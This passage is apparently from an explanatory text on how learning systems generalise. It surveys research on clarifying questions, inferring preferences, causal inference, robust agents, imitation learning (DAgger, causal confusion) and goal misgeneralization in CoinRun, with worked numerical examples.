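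People can also answer by changing the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested this in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* with a robot that was supposed to avoid a laptop beside a cup. Moving the robot away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, and none of the models they tried learned that only the laptop mattered. When they moved the laptop instead and kept the robot's path fixed, one of the models learned approximately the right preference. They made these corrections themselves, so it is still unclear whether ordinary users would choose helpful ones.

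### Questions that an agent plans but does not ask

An assistant that can ask questions in plain words still has to ask enough questions. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that turns requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A request to "rank the products" might mean ranking them by sales, price or rating. On 171 requests with an average of 3.6 such ambiguities each, the model gave the correct result 22.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 74.3% when it could examine the database and ask questions.

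Telling the model to ask two questions gave 64.9% accuracy, and telling it to ask ten gave 88.9%. But with a target of ten, the model asked an average of 2.9 questions about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user could not answer.

Li and colleagues then told the model to list its questions in advance. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3, often because a few answers had made it confident enough to stop. So they built PlanPool, a program that keeps the list outside the model and accepts a final answer only when the model has asked or deliberately dropped every question.

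| Method | Correct result | Correct, every ambiguity raised | Correct, some ambiguity never raised | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model decides when to ask | 74.3% | 33.9% | 40.4% | 2.3 |
| model plans its questions | 79.5% | 42.1% | 37.4% | 3.3 |
| PlanPool | 81.3% | 49.1% | 32.2% | 4.2 |

Even with PlanPool, about two in five correct results relied on at least one assumption the model never raised with the user. These results are like a held-out score on red squares, because the same assumption could be wrong for the next user. On a second set of 225 requests, PlanPool raised more of the ambiguities but was no more accurate overall than the model that decided for itself when to ask.

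It is sometimes reasonable to assume an answer without asking. If nine users in ten mean "by sales", asking is worthwhile only when a wrong report is more than ten times as bad for the user as the interruption. The experiment did not measure the burden of being interrupted, because the user was played by another copy of the same language model, which was given the correct details. Real users may lose patience, or may not have decided which ranking they want.

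### Inputs that people cannot judge

The most informative question for a learner may make no sense to a person. Eric Baum and Kenneth Lang found this in 1992, when they had a neural network for recognising handwritten characters construct its own images for people to label. Many of the images fell between two characters and looked like neither. A learner trained on red squares and blue circles could construct a purple square with rounded corners. The customer has no rule for such an item, so any label would be close to a guess, but the learner would treat it as evidence.

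Tamkin et al. and Lee et al. avoid most of this problem by choosing from a pool of real unlabelled inputs. This works only if the pool contains cases that separate the rules. If it has no red circles, someone has to make one, which is fine as long as people can recognise and label it. The developer should also allow "cannot tell" as an answer. The participants who compared robot paths had only two buttons, one for each path, so the robot would have recorded a preference even from someone who had none.

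### Wishes and mistakes

A clear question can still get an answer that does not match what the person wants. If the mistakes are random, asking again helps. With a 10% chance of error on each answer, the majority of three independent answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But asking again does not help if the person makes the same mistake each time, such as always misreading the colour of unusual items.

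Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot separate such mistakes from wishes. They describe a person's behaviour π as the result of a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions:

$$\pi=p(R)$$

For any behaviour and any *R*, some planner produces that behaviour from that *R*, so observing the behaviour does not rule out any *R*. Suppose a customer labels every red circle 0 and every blue square 1. Each row of the table explains these answers.

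| What the customer wants | How the customer answers |
|---|---|
| to sort by mould | correctly |
| the reverse of sorting by mould | always the opposite of what they want |
| to sort by paint | misreads the colour whenever it does not go with the usual shape |
| nothing in particular | by a fixed habit that happens to follow shape |

These explanations predict the same label for every item, so asking about another item cannot separate them. Asking "Did you mean that?" doesn't separate them either, because the reply is more behaviour, and each explanation can be extended to account for it.

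It seems natural to reject the stranger rows because they are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not reliably do this. Any pair (*p*, *R*) that produces the behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct it. If *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, then for some fixed constant *c*

$$K(p,R)\ge K(\pi)-c$$

A few absurd pairs come close to this minimum. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, and in another, the person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. A realistic account must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. A learner that prefers the simplest pair may therefore infer that people never make mistakes, or always do.

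They argue that the learner needs some assumptions about how wishes relate to behaviour, and that more observations cannot supply them. They do not conclude that nobody can ever learn what people want. A common reply is that people already share many such assumptions. For example, we expect someone to answer more accurately when rested than when rushed, and we treat a sincere "I pressed the wrong button" as evidence of a mistake. Merker and colleagues' robots rely on assumptions like these. Their model does not allow $\beta_i$ to be negative, which excludes people who consistently act against their own wishes, and it assumes that people attend to a feature once the robot names it.

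Another reply is to learn people's typical mistakes from tasks where their goals are known. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people in 2019. Learning how the person planned could work better than assuming the wrong kind of mistake. But it required an approximate model of planning, whose errors outweighed the benefit. The approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake when their goals are unknown.

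Armstrong and Mindermann's argument seems sound for a learner that has only behaviour to learn from. Developers usually know more, so in practice the harder problem is systematic human mistakes that their assumptions do not cover. One precaution is to ask about facts and wishes separately. If the only question put to the mushroom eater is "Would you eat this?", a refusal could mean that the eater believes the mushroom is poisonous or merely dislikes the taste. An expert can say whether it is poisonous, and the eater can say how much they would mind throwing away a good one.

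## Intervene when recorded data cannot separate cause from correlation

People can tell a developer about facts and what they want, but they may not know what would happen if someone changed something for the first time, and existing records may not show it either. Suppose a factory checks its machines every hour and records whether each one is vibrating (X = 1) and whether it is hot (Y = 1). Each is true half the time. 80% of the vibrating machines are hot, compared with 20% of the still ones. The managers want cooler machines and are considering clamping them down to stop the vibration.

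That would help if vibration causes heat through friction. But heat might instead cause vibration by making parts expand, or a heavy load might cause both.

### One set of records, three explanations

The probability of any combination of X and Y can be written in two ways:

$$P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The left side describes a world where vibration causes heat, and the right side describes one where heat causes vibration. In both, 40% of machines are hot and vibrating, 40% are cool and still, 10% are hot and still, and 10% are cool and vibrating. A million more records would therefore give no evidence for either causal direction.

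To intervene is to set a variable from outside rather than observe the value it happened to take. Setting X to 1 is usually written do(X = 1). Shaking machines makes 80% of them hot if vibration causes heat, but leaves the share of hot machines at 50% if heat causes vibration. The last row of the table assumes that half the machines carry a heavy load, and that vibration and heat each match the load about 89% of the time.

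| Explanation | Hot, among machines seen vibrating | Hot, if someone shakes the machines | Vibrating, if someone heats the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| vibration causes heat | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| heat causes vibration | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| load causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the managers shake 20 machines chosen at random. They should expect about 16 to be hot if vibration causes heat and about 10 if it does not. If they decide that vibration is the cause when at least 14 are hot, they will be wrong about 9% of the time if it is the cause and about 6% if it is not. This trial cannot separate the last two rows, but the managers don't need it to, because clamping would be useless in both.

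The records narrow the share of machines that would be hot after shaking to between 40% and 90%. Half the machines would have been vibrating anyway, and 80% of those are hot, which is 40% of all machines. The records contain no data on how the other half would respond to shaking, so anywhere from none to all of them could be hot.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this difficulty is general. They describe a system by a structural causal model, which has a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables and unmeasured background factors. Setting a variable replaces its rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted the questions people can ask about such a system into three layers.

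| Layer | Question about the machines |
|---|---|
| Seeing | How many of the vibrating machines are hot? |
| Doing | How many machines would be hot if someone shook them all? |
| Imagining | This machine vibrated and overheated. Would it have stayed cool if someone had clamped it? |

A layer collapses into a lower one if every model that matches the system's answers on the lower layer also matches all its answers on the higher one. The theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, no layer collapses. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero chance of being an exception. Doing never collapses into seeing, because for every model, some other model gives the same observed probabilities but a different result for some intervention.

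Similarly, experimental data can fail to answer questions in the third layer. Suppose half the patients given a drug in a trial survive, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. If a patient took the drug and died, they would have died without it under the first explanation and lived under the second. A court deciding who is to blame for the death needs to know which explanation is true. A hospital choosing between giving the drug to everyone and giving it to no one does not, because half the patients survive either way.

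The theorem implies that some causal questions, but not necessarily all, cannot be answered from lower-layer data alone without further assumptions. Most causal research therefore adds assumptions, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that these must go beyond those needed to study associations.

### When observation is enough

If vibration always starts before a machine heats up, heat does not cause the vibration. If the managers can also rule out a common cause, the recorded 80% is the answer they want, and they can skip the trial. With numerical measurements, assuming a particular form for the relationship and its noise can sometimes reveal the direction of causation too.

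With three or more variables, researchers often assume faithfulness, which means that variables never look unrelated just because two effects cancel out. Suppose load and room temperature are unrelated, but each is related to heat. If there are no hidden common causes, heat must be an effect of both, because any other arrangement would make load and room temperature related. But this reasoning does not always reveal the direction of cause. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y, and a reversed chain that produces exactly the same observations. For one choice of parameters, when X is set to 1, Y equals 1 in 82% of cases in the first chain and 50% in the second.

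The most common method is adjustment, which compares cases that are alike in whatever might have caused both X and Y. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented hospital where doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the others. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But everyone with high blood pressure in this hospital also has a natural resistance to the disease, so resistant patients are more likely both to get the drug and to survive.

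| | High blood pressure (about 24% of patients) | Others (about 76%) | Everyone, as recorded | Everyone, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survive with the drug | 100% | 2% | 74% | 25% |
| survive without it | 70% | 31% | 32% | 40% |

The recorded averages mix the two groups in different proportions, because most patients on the drug had high blood pressure. Adjustment weights each group by its share of all patients. If *z* is the patient's blood pressure group,

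$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

For the drug this is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164, or 25%. Giving the drug to everyone would lower survival from 40% to 25%, although the drug looks helpful in the raw records. The doctors should still give it to patients with high blood pressure, because about 47% of all patients would survive if only that group got it.

The hospital's records contain no measure of resistance, but the adjustment still works because the doctors decide by blood pressure alone. If they also considered how ill a patient seemed and did not write it down, the adjusted figures could be wrong. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models with a hidden common cause that match in every observation of X and Y and in which variables affect which. Yet setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 in 62.5% of cases in one model and 25% in the other. The developer cannot detect this problem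 by checking the recorded data, so someone who knows how the doctors decide has to say whether the records leave out anything they consider.

Records from several sources can help if conditions differed between them. If a factory started heating its machines and they then vibrated more, that would be evidence that heat causes vibration, provided nothing else changed. Invariant risk minimisation relies on such differences between environments.

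### Who needs the answer

A maintenance planner who only predicts which machines are hot doesn't need to know which of the three explanations is correct, because guessing "hot" for the vibrating machines is right 80% of the time under all of them. The managers do need to know, because they want to set X themselves.

We can calculate how much that answer is worth. Suppose a hot machine costs the factory 100 per shift and clamping one costs 10. If vibration causes heat, clamping cuts the share of hot machines from 50% to 20%, which saves 30 per machine for a net gain of 20. If it doesn't, clamping wastes 10. If the managers think the two possibilities equally likely, clamping every machine gains 5 per machine per shift on average. If they knew the answer, they would clamp only when it works and gain 10 on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to 5 per machine per shift, which is little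 for one old machine but easily pays for a trial in a factory with hundreds.

The planner can ignore the causal direction only while vibration arises in the same way as before. Once the managers clamp every machine, the planner's rule predicts that all of them are cool. If vibration causes heat, this prediction is still right 80% of the time, but otherwise it is right only half the time. So a forecaster who never acts on a variable still needs to know the causal direction if someone else will act on it.

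### What a robust agent must have learned

Models often face many such changes after deployment. Richens and Everitt (2024) ask in *Robust agents learn causal world models* what an agent must know to cope with all of them. Their agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and the state of the world. Someone may then shift the world by intervening on its variables, for example by fixing one, flipping it, or choosing at random between such changes. The agent's regret is how much less reward it gets on average than the best possible policy would get after the shift.

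Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with no regret under all these shifts must have learned the causal structure. Its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects the reward. If the agent has small regret, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove that a good enough causal model is sufficient for low regret.

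The proof looks for the shift at which the agent changes its mind, and the factory gives a small version of it. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a machine is hot without any sensor readings, and earns 1 for a correct guess. We tell it that someone will shake the machine with probability *q* and will otherwise force it to be cool. The chance that the machine is hot is then

$$q\times P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$$

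The agent should switch its guess from "cool" to "hot" when the chance that "hot" is correct passes one half. If vibration causes heat, that happens at *q* = 0.625. If it does not, the chance only reaches one half at *q* = 1, so the agent never has a reason to switch. We can therefore work out the effect of shaking from the agent's guesses alone. If the agent may have a regret of up to 0.05, it could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, and our estimate of the 80% effect could be from 76% to 84%.

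The theorem has several conditions:

1. The agent does well under all mixtures of these shifts, applied to any variable in the environment, including variables it does not observe.
2. The agent's decision does not change the part of the world that determines its reward.
3. The best decision depends on how the world's variables are distributed, so no single policy is best everywhere.
4. The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward varies but never its average.

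Richens and Everitt also tell the agent which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much knowledge. The second condition excludes most robots, but later work relaxes it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as an industrial robot that moves around and transforms products. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that pursue many goals in one environment. If the goals take several steps, such agents must have learned how their actions change the environment, but an agent that optimises only for the next step need not have learned this.

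The first condition is very demanding, and the theorem does not show that any existing system meets it. An agent that handles fewer kinds of shift may need only part of the causal model, or none if its inductive bias happens to suit the task. "Learned" here means only that someone could recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not contain anything that looks like a diagram.

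If the training set consists only of the factory's hourly records, no architecture or training method can guarantee good guesses under all these shifts. The learner would have to find the causal direction, and the records fit both directions equally well. Richens and Everitt similarly say that transfer between domains can contain a hidden problem of causal discovery.

### Learning from other people's experiments

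Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model trained on a fixed dataset can learn about causes. The dataset may contain records of other people's interventions, and the model can copy how those people experimented. If it can run its own experiments after training, it can find causal links that were absent from its training data.

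They divide an expert's behaviour into two phases. The expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first phase can be a fixed routine, which is easy to imitate. An agent that imitates it starts the second phase with all the information the expert would have had, so nothing in principle prevents it from choosing well. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network does so.

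To test this, they built an environment with five variables, A to E, and generated new causal links between them for every episode. The agent had five steps in which to experiment and then had to make one variable as large as possible. It learned only by imitating recorded episodes from an expert. In those records, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. In the test episodes, D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from that influence to E. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than four simpler strategies did, including repeating whichever action had produced the highest value and choosing the variable most correlated with the goal.

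One version had ten variables and a cue that marked five of them as relevant. The agent learned to experiment only on the marked variables, even for combinations it had never seen in training. This matters because a real experimenter can rarely test everything.

Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues resembles the red squares case. The agent had to pick up the object that was the odd one out. In training, that object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which feature counted. Some agents were trained both to imitate the expert and to predict explanations that mentioned shape. When a different object was later the odd one out in each feature, these agents chose the one with the odd shape. Agents whose explanations mentioned another feature chose by that feature. The explanations supplied the missing information, as the documents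 about clerks did for the Dispatch models.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been trained to predict text. They showed it four example games in which a player experimented to find out which feature earned a reward, and it was always one of the same two features. The model then played a game in which a third feature earned the reward. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had chosen the example games based on how well the model did with the two familiar features, so a prompt with unselected examples might work less well.

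These results are convincing evidence that a model can learn how to experiment from a fixed dataset. They do not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the expert's records already contained interventions and the agent made more of its own during the test. In a follow-up, agents that could only observe during the test did worse. An agent with the same training would shake some machines to find out whether vibration heats them, but it could not determine the answer until it had done so or had read about someone who had.

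Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that the agents could choose from only a few actions. They expect models that also learn from their own actions to develop more reliable strategies. Imitation also has hazards, such as causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes an effect of the expert's action for its cause.

### Planning the trial and keeping the records

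The managers should choose at random which machines to shake. If the foreman picks them, he may prefer heavily loaded machines, which brings back the common cause the trial was meant to remove. The managers also need to change vibration and nothing else. A motor bolted to the casing might itself warm the machine, so clamping some machines would be a better test, and clamping is also the action they are considering. If vibration causes heat, about 4 of 20 clamped machines should be hot, compared with about 10 if it does not.

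Some interventions are too dangerous, expensive or unethical to try. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that people then reason from similar cases. Someone who knows that fire burns and that a stove works by getting hot does not need to touch the stove. A language model can suggest such analogies. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models learn rough expectations about causes from scientific writing, and cites tests in which GPT-4 judged the direction of causation between pairs of variables with accuracy well above chance. For the factory, a model might generate the explanation that friction produces heat. This general knowledge about machines is a good reason to test vibration first, but these particular machines may be hot for another reason.

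Whoever runs a trial should record which values someone set and which occurred on their own. Suppose heat causes vibration, and the managers set vibration at random in half of the hourly checks, shaking some machines and clamping others. Vibration and heat will agree in 80% of the ordinary checks and 50% of the trial ones. If the log does not mark the trial checks, the managers will see only 65% agreement overall, which they would also see if vibration weakly caused heat.

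## Let the learner act when its own actions change what it meets

In the factory, a wrong guess about one machine has no effect on the next machine. In many other tasks, each decision changes the situation the learner faces next. A car that steers a little too far left ends up nearer the kerb, and recordings of a good driver may contain no pictures taken from there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In imitation learning, an expert does a task while a computer records each situation and the expert's action, and a learner trains on the records. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats each record as an ordinary labelled example. The training distribution then depends on the expert's actions, but the deployment distribution depends on the trained clone's. On-policy data, which come from situations the learner's own actions lead to, can supply some of the missing cases.

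### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare how errors grow with and without on-policy data. Suppose a run has *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone stays on the expert's path until its first mistake. The chance of any mistake on that path is at most *T*ε, and a mistake can spoil at most *T* steps. If *J* is the expected total cost, π the clone and π* the expert, then

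$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound on the added cost is 100. No run can exceed that anyway, so the bound is uninformative. A clone could reach this limit by always getting the first step wrong and never recovering, even if it would have been right in the expert's other 99 situations. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the clone never recovers from the first, about 37 steps go wrong on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example from sequence prediction in which a second mistake in effect undoes the first, and the formula for that example gives an average of about 29 wrong steps. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the average would be one.

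Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

Now let ε be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself meets. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine the learner acting for the whole run, then the expert taking over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on until the expert acts throughout. Each change alters the expected cost by at most *u* times the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at that step. Adding up the *T* changes gives

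$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

| How easily the expert can recover from a wrong action | *u* | Highest added cost at 1% error over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| immediately | 1 | 1 |
| after a few bad steps | 5 | 5 |
| never | 100 | 100 |

When a mistake is irreversible, DAgger's bound is therefore no better than the bound for cloning.

The comparison also treats two different error rates as equal. A clone that is wrong 1% of the time on a good driver's route may be wrong far more often near the kerb. DAgger's guarantee uses the lowest error rate that any single policy in the family can achieve on all the situations collected, which may be high if the family is too simple. The guarantee also requires a suitable loss function and a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, and its bound includes an added constant.

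Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from a small version of the picture. When the controller trained only on the person's laps, adding more laps did not improve it, because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, it stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Mario game, a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Data collected while the learner itself played included those stuck positions, and the learner eventually got past the obstacles.

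DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words letter by letter, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The learner's last guess was only a small part of its next input, so a mistake had little effect on what it met next.

### When recordings are enough

Later theory narrows the gap between cloning and DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the same loss that language models usually train on, −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert and a finite family Π that contains the expert's policy, *n* demonstrations guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

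$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *J* is the expected total reward, $\hat\pi$ is the clone and *R* is the highest total reward possible. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the clone loses at most about 8.5% of *R*, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward, *R* grows with the length of the run, so the limit on the loss grows linearly with length rather than quadratically.

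The earlier calculation assumed a 1% error rate for runs of any length. When the same policy applies at every step, longer demonstrations contain more evidence about it, so the error rate can fall as runs get longer. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in a run. If it doesn't depart, it stays within the situations that the recordings cover. They also prove that without further assumptions about the family, no method that questions the expert during training can improve on this linear growth in every task.

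This guarantee can fail if the family does not contain the expert's policy. A linear controller probably could not reproduce a person's steering from a tiny picture, which may be why extra laps did not help in the racing game. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the run's length. Foster and colleagues accept that interaction probably has benefits in practice, and that existing theory is often too coarse to explain them.

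Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cause a different problem because a clone almost never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the clone's small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the expert acts smoothly and the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. An error of 0.001 that grows by 10% a step reaches about 13.8 after 100 steps.

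Their proof uses two possible systems that the demonstrations do not distinguish. Each has an expert who keeps it stable, but whose policy would destabilise the other. The clone could be in either system, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations well will destabilise one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert.

More complex policies can avoid this result, for example through action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without new observations. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the growth of errors. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations vary enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. But if the system may be unstable, no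 method that learns only from the expert's runs can rule out exponential growth in errors. These are worst-case results. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, its performance did not get worse as the runs got longer.

### Why seeing more can make a clone worse

A clone can also fail because it has learned the wrong rule from the expert's situations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a clone that sees the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, and fail to brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is hidden, the clone has to learn when to brake by watching the road.

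Suppose the expert switches between braking and not braking once every 20 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action then matches 95% of the recorded decisions. But on the road, a car that follows this policy and starts without braking will never brake. Testing on held-out recordings would miss this failure, because the previous action in the recordings is always the expert's.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. They added the previous action to some clones' input, for example as a small number in a corner of the screen. Those clones needed far more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the clone given the previous action predicted held-out recordings better but played worse.

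De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. Only one of the two clones saw the car's past positions.

| Measure | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| prediction error on recorded driving | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The collision counts have wide margins (2.55 and 5.72), but all three driving measures favour the clone that saw less.

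To correct the clones, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any chosen subset of the features, then searched for the right subset in two ways. First, they ran the policies and recorded only the total reward from each run. Tens of runs were enough to find the right features in two simple control tasks and recover most of the lost performance. Second, they asked the expert about situations in which the policies disagreed most. On the control tasks, this needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took hundreds to reach similar rewards on one task and tens of thousands on the other. The expert's answers did not help on the three video games, where agreeing with the expert was an imperfect guide to earning reward, but running the policies did.

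The search needs each feature to have its own number. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the features together in one task, the results got worse. Locatello and colleagues showed that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that a learner will separate them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading feature by hand. The paper's own method needs no interaction, but only because its developers already know that the previous action is the shortcut.

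Other remedies use different kinds of outside information. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they demonstrate. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the state in which a run starts. Varying the start could help with an example in *CIVIL* (2025), where a robot learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stands beside it. Demonstrations that start with the bowl somewhere else would show whether the robot should go to the cup or to the place beside the bowl.

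### Recorded play and new levels

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You et al., 2024) compares learning from recordings with learning by acting when the test uses new situations. The experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that can generate any number of levels. Online agents learned by playing, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Offline learners received a million steps recorded from trained agents playing 200 levels. Some learned to copy the recorded actions, while others used offline reinforcement learning, which estimates from recorded rewards which actions would do best.

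Every offline method scored lower than the online agents on 100 new levels. Behavioural cloning was the best of the offline methods, even when half the recorded steps came from an agent only half as good as the expert. This was surprising because offline reinforcement learning should be better at ignoring bad decisions. Offline reinforcement learning did match or beat cloning on most games when training and testing used the same single level and the recordings included weaker play. Mediratta and colleagues note that developers had designed and tested these methods mainly on single environments.

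They then varied the variety and the amount of data separately. With the data fixed at a million recorded steps, raising the number of levels from 200 to as many as 100,000 clearly improved scores on new levels. With 200 levels, raising the number of steps from one million to ten million improved scores only slightly, and the gap between old and new levels stayed about the same.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of acting. In the experiment on variety, the online agents trained on 25 million steps of play, far more than the offline learners received. Their experience also included early mistakes, while the expert recordings came only from agents that had finished training. But ten times as many expert steps helped very little, so the amount of data alone probably does not explain the difference.

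### Acting so as to find out

A learner that can act in deployment can sometimes discover the right answer there, but ordinary training may not teach it to try. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows this with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name it. It loses a point for each wrong guess and can keep guessing until it is right, which ends the game.

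Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a standard reinforcement-learning method. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly on the first try or kept repeating the same wrong answer. In training, the agent could learn the label of every picture, so the best policy was always to give that label. It didn't need to learn what to do after a wrong guess.

Suppose the agent gives a picture a 50% chance of being a shirt, a 30% chance of being a coat and a 20% chance of being a dress, and these probabilities are accurate. If the game stops after 20 guesses, the expected number of wrong guesses is as follows.

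| Strategy | Wrong guesses on average |
|---|---|
| always say "shirt" | 10 |
| choose one of the three at random each time | 2.0 |
| choose at random each time, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.9 |
| say "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.7 |

The best strategy needs memory, even though the picture never changes. An agent without memory does best by choosing labels at random, each with a chance proportional to the square root of the probability that it is correct.

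Ghosh and colleagues describe the agent's problem as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. Here the hidden part is which of several possible worlds the agent is in, given that its training data *D* fit all of them. Each run secretly draws one world *M* according to its probability given *D*, and the value of a policy is its average reward over these worlds:

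$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\,[J_M(\pi)]$$

If the agent's starting beliefs are right, this equals its expected reward in deployment. The formula applies directly to candidate rules. Suppose a sorting robot assigns equal probability to the rules "red" and "square", and a buzzer sounds whenever it puts an item in the wrong bin. It should try one bin for the first red circle, remember the result, and use the rule that fits it from then on.

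The best policy may even take an action that would be second best in every possible world. In another example, a robot has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time. A robot that could read every map perfectly would always use the map. But if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it should look through the windows, even though the map was better in every zoo it trained in.

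Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, approximates this uncertainty by training four policies on different random selections of the training levels. It penalises each policy for differing from a combined policy that keeps every action that at least one of the four favours. On four Procgen games known for large gaps between training and test scores, LEEP did better than PPO on three and about as well on the fourth. When trained on only 50 maze levels, PPO ended with a lower test score than an untrained agent, while LEEP avoided that decline.

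Four policies give only a rough picture of what the agent does not know. They also cannot reveal an ambiguity present in every training level, because every random selection of those levels contains it too.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated such an ambiguity in the Procgen game CoinRun. The player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In test levels where the coin was elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end.

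These agents had learned entirely from on-policy data, with 200 million steps of play on 100,000 levels. But no action in the game could move the coin, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward wherever the agent went. Further play on those levels could not distinguish the two goals.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. When the coin was moved in just 2% of the levels (2,000 of 100,000), agents ran past it far less often, and moving it in more levels reduced the failures further. In the Dispatch experiments, a similar share of conflicting examples overrode the documents about clerks. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin collected it somewhat more often than an agent that could not see the coin at all, so they did not ignore it completely.

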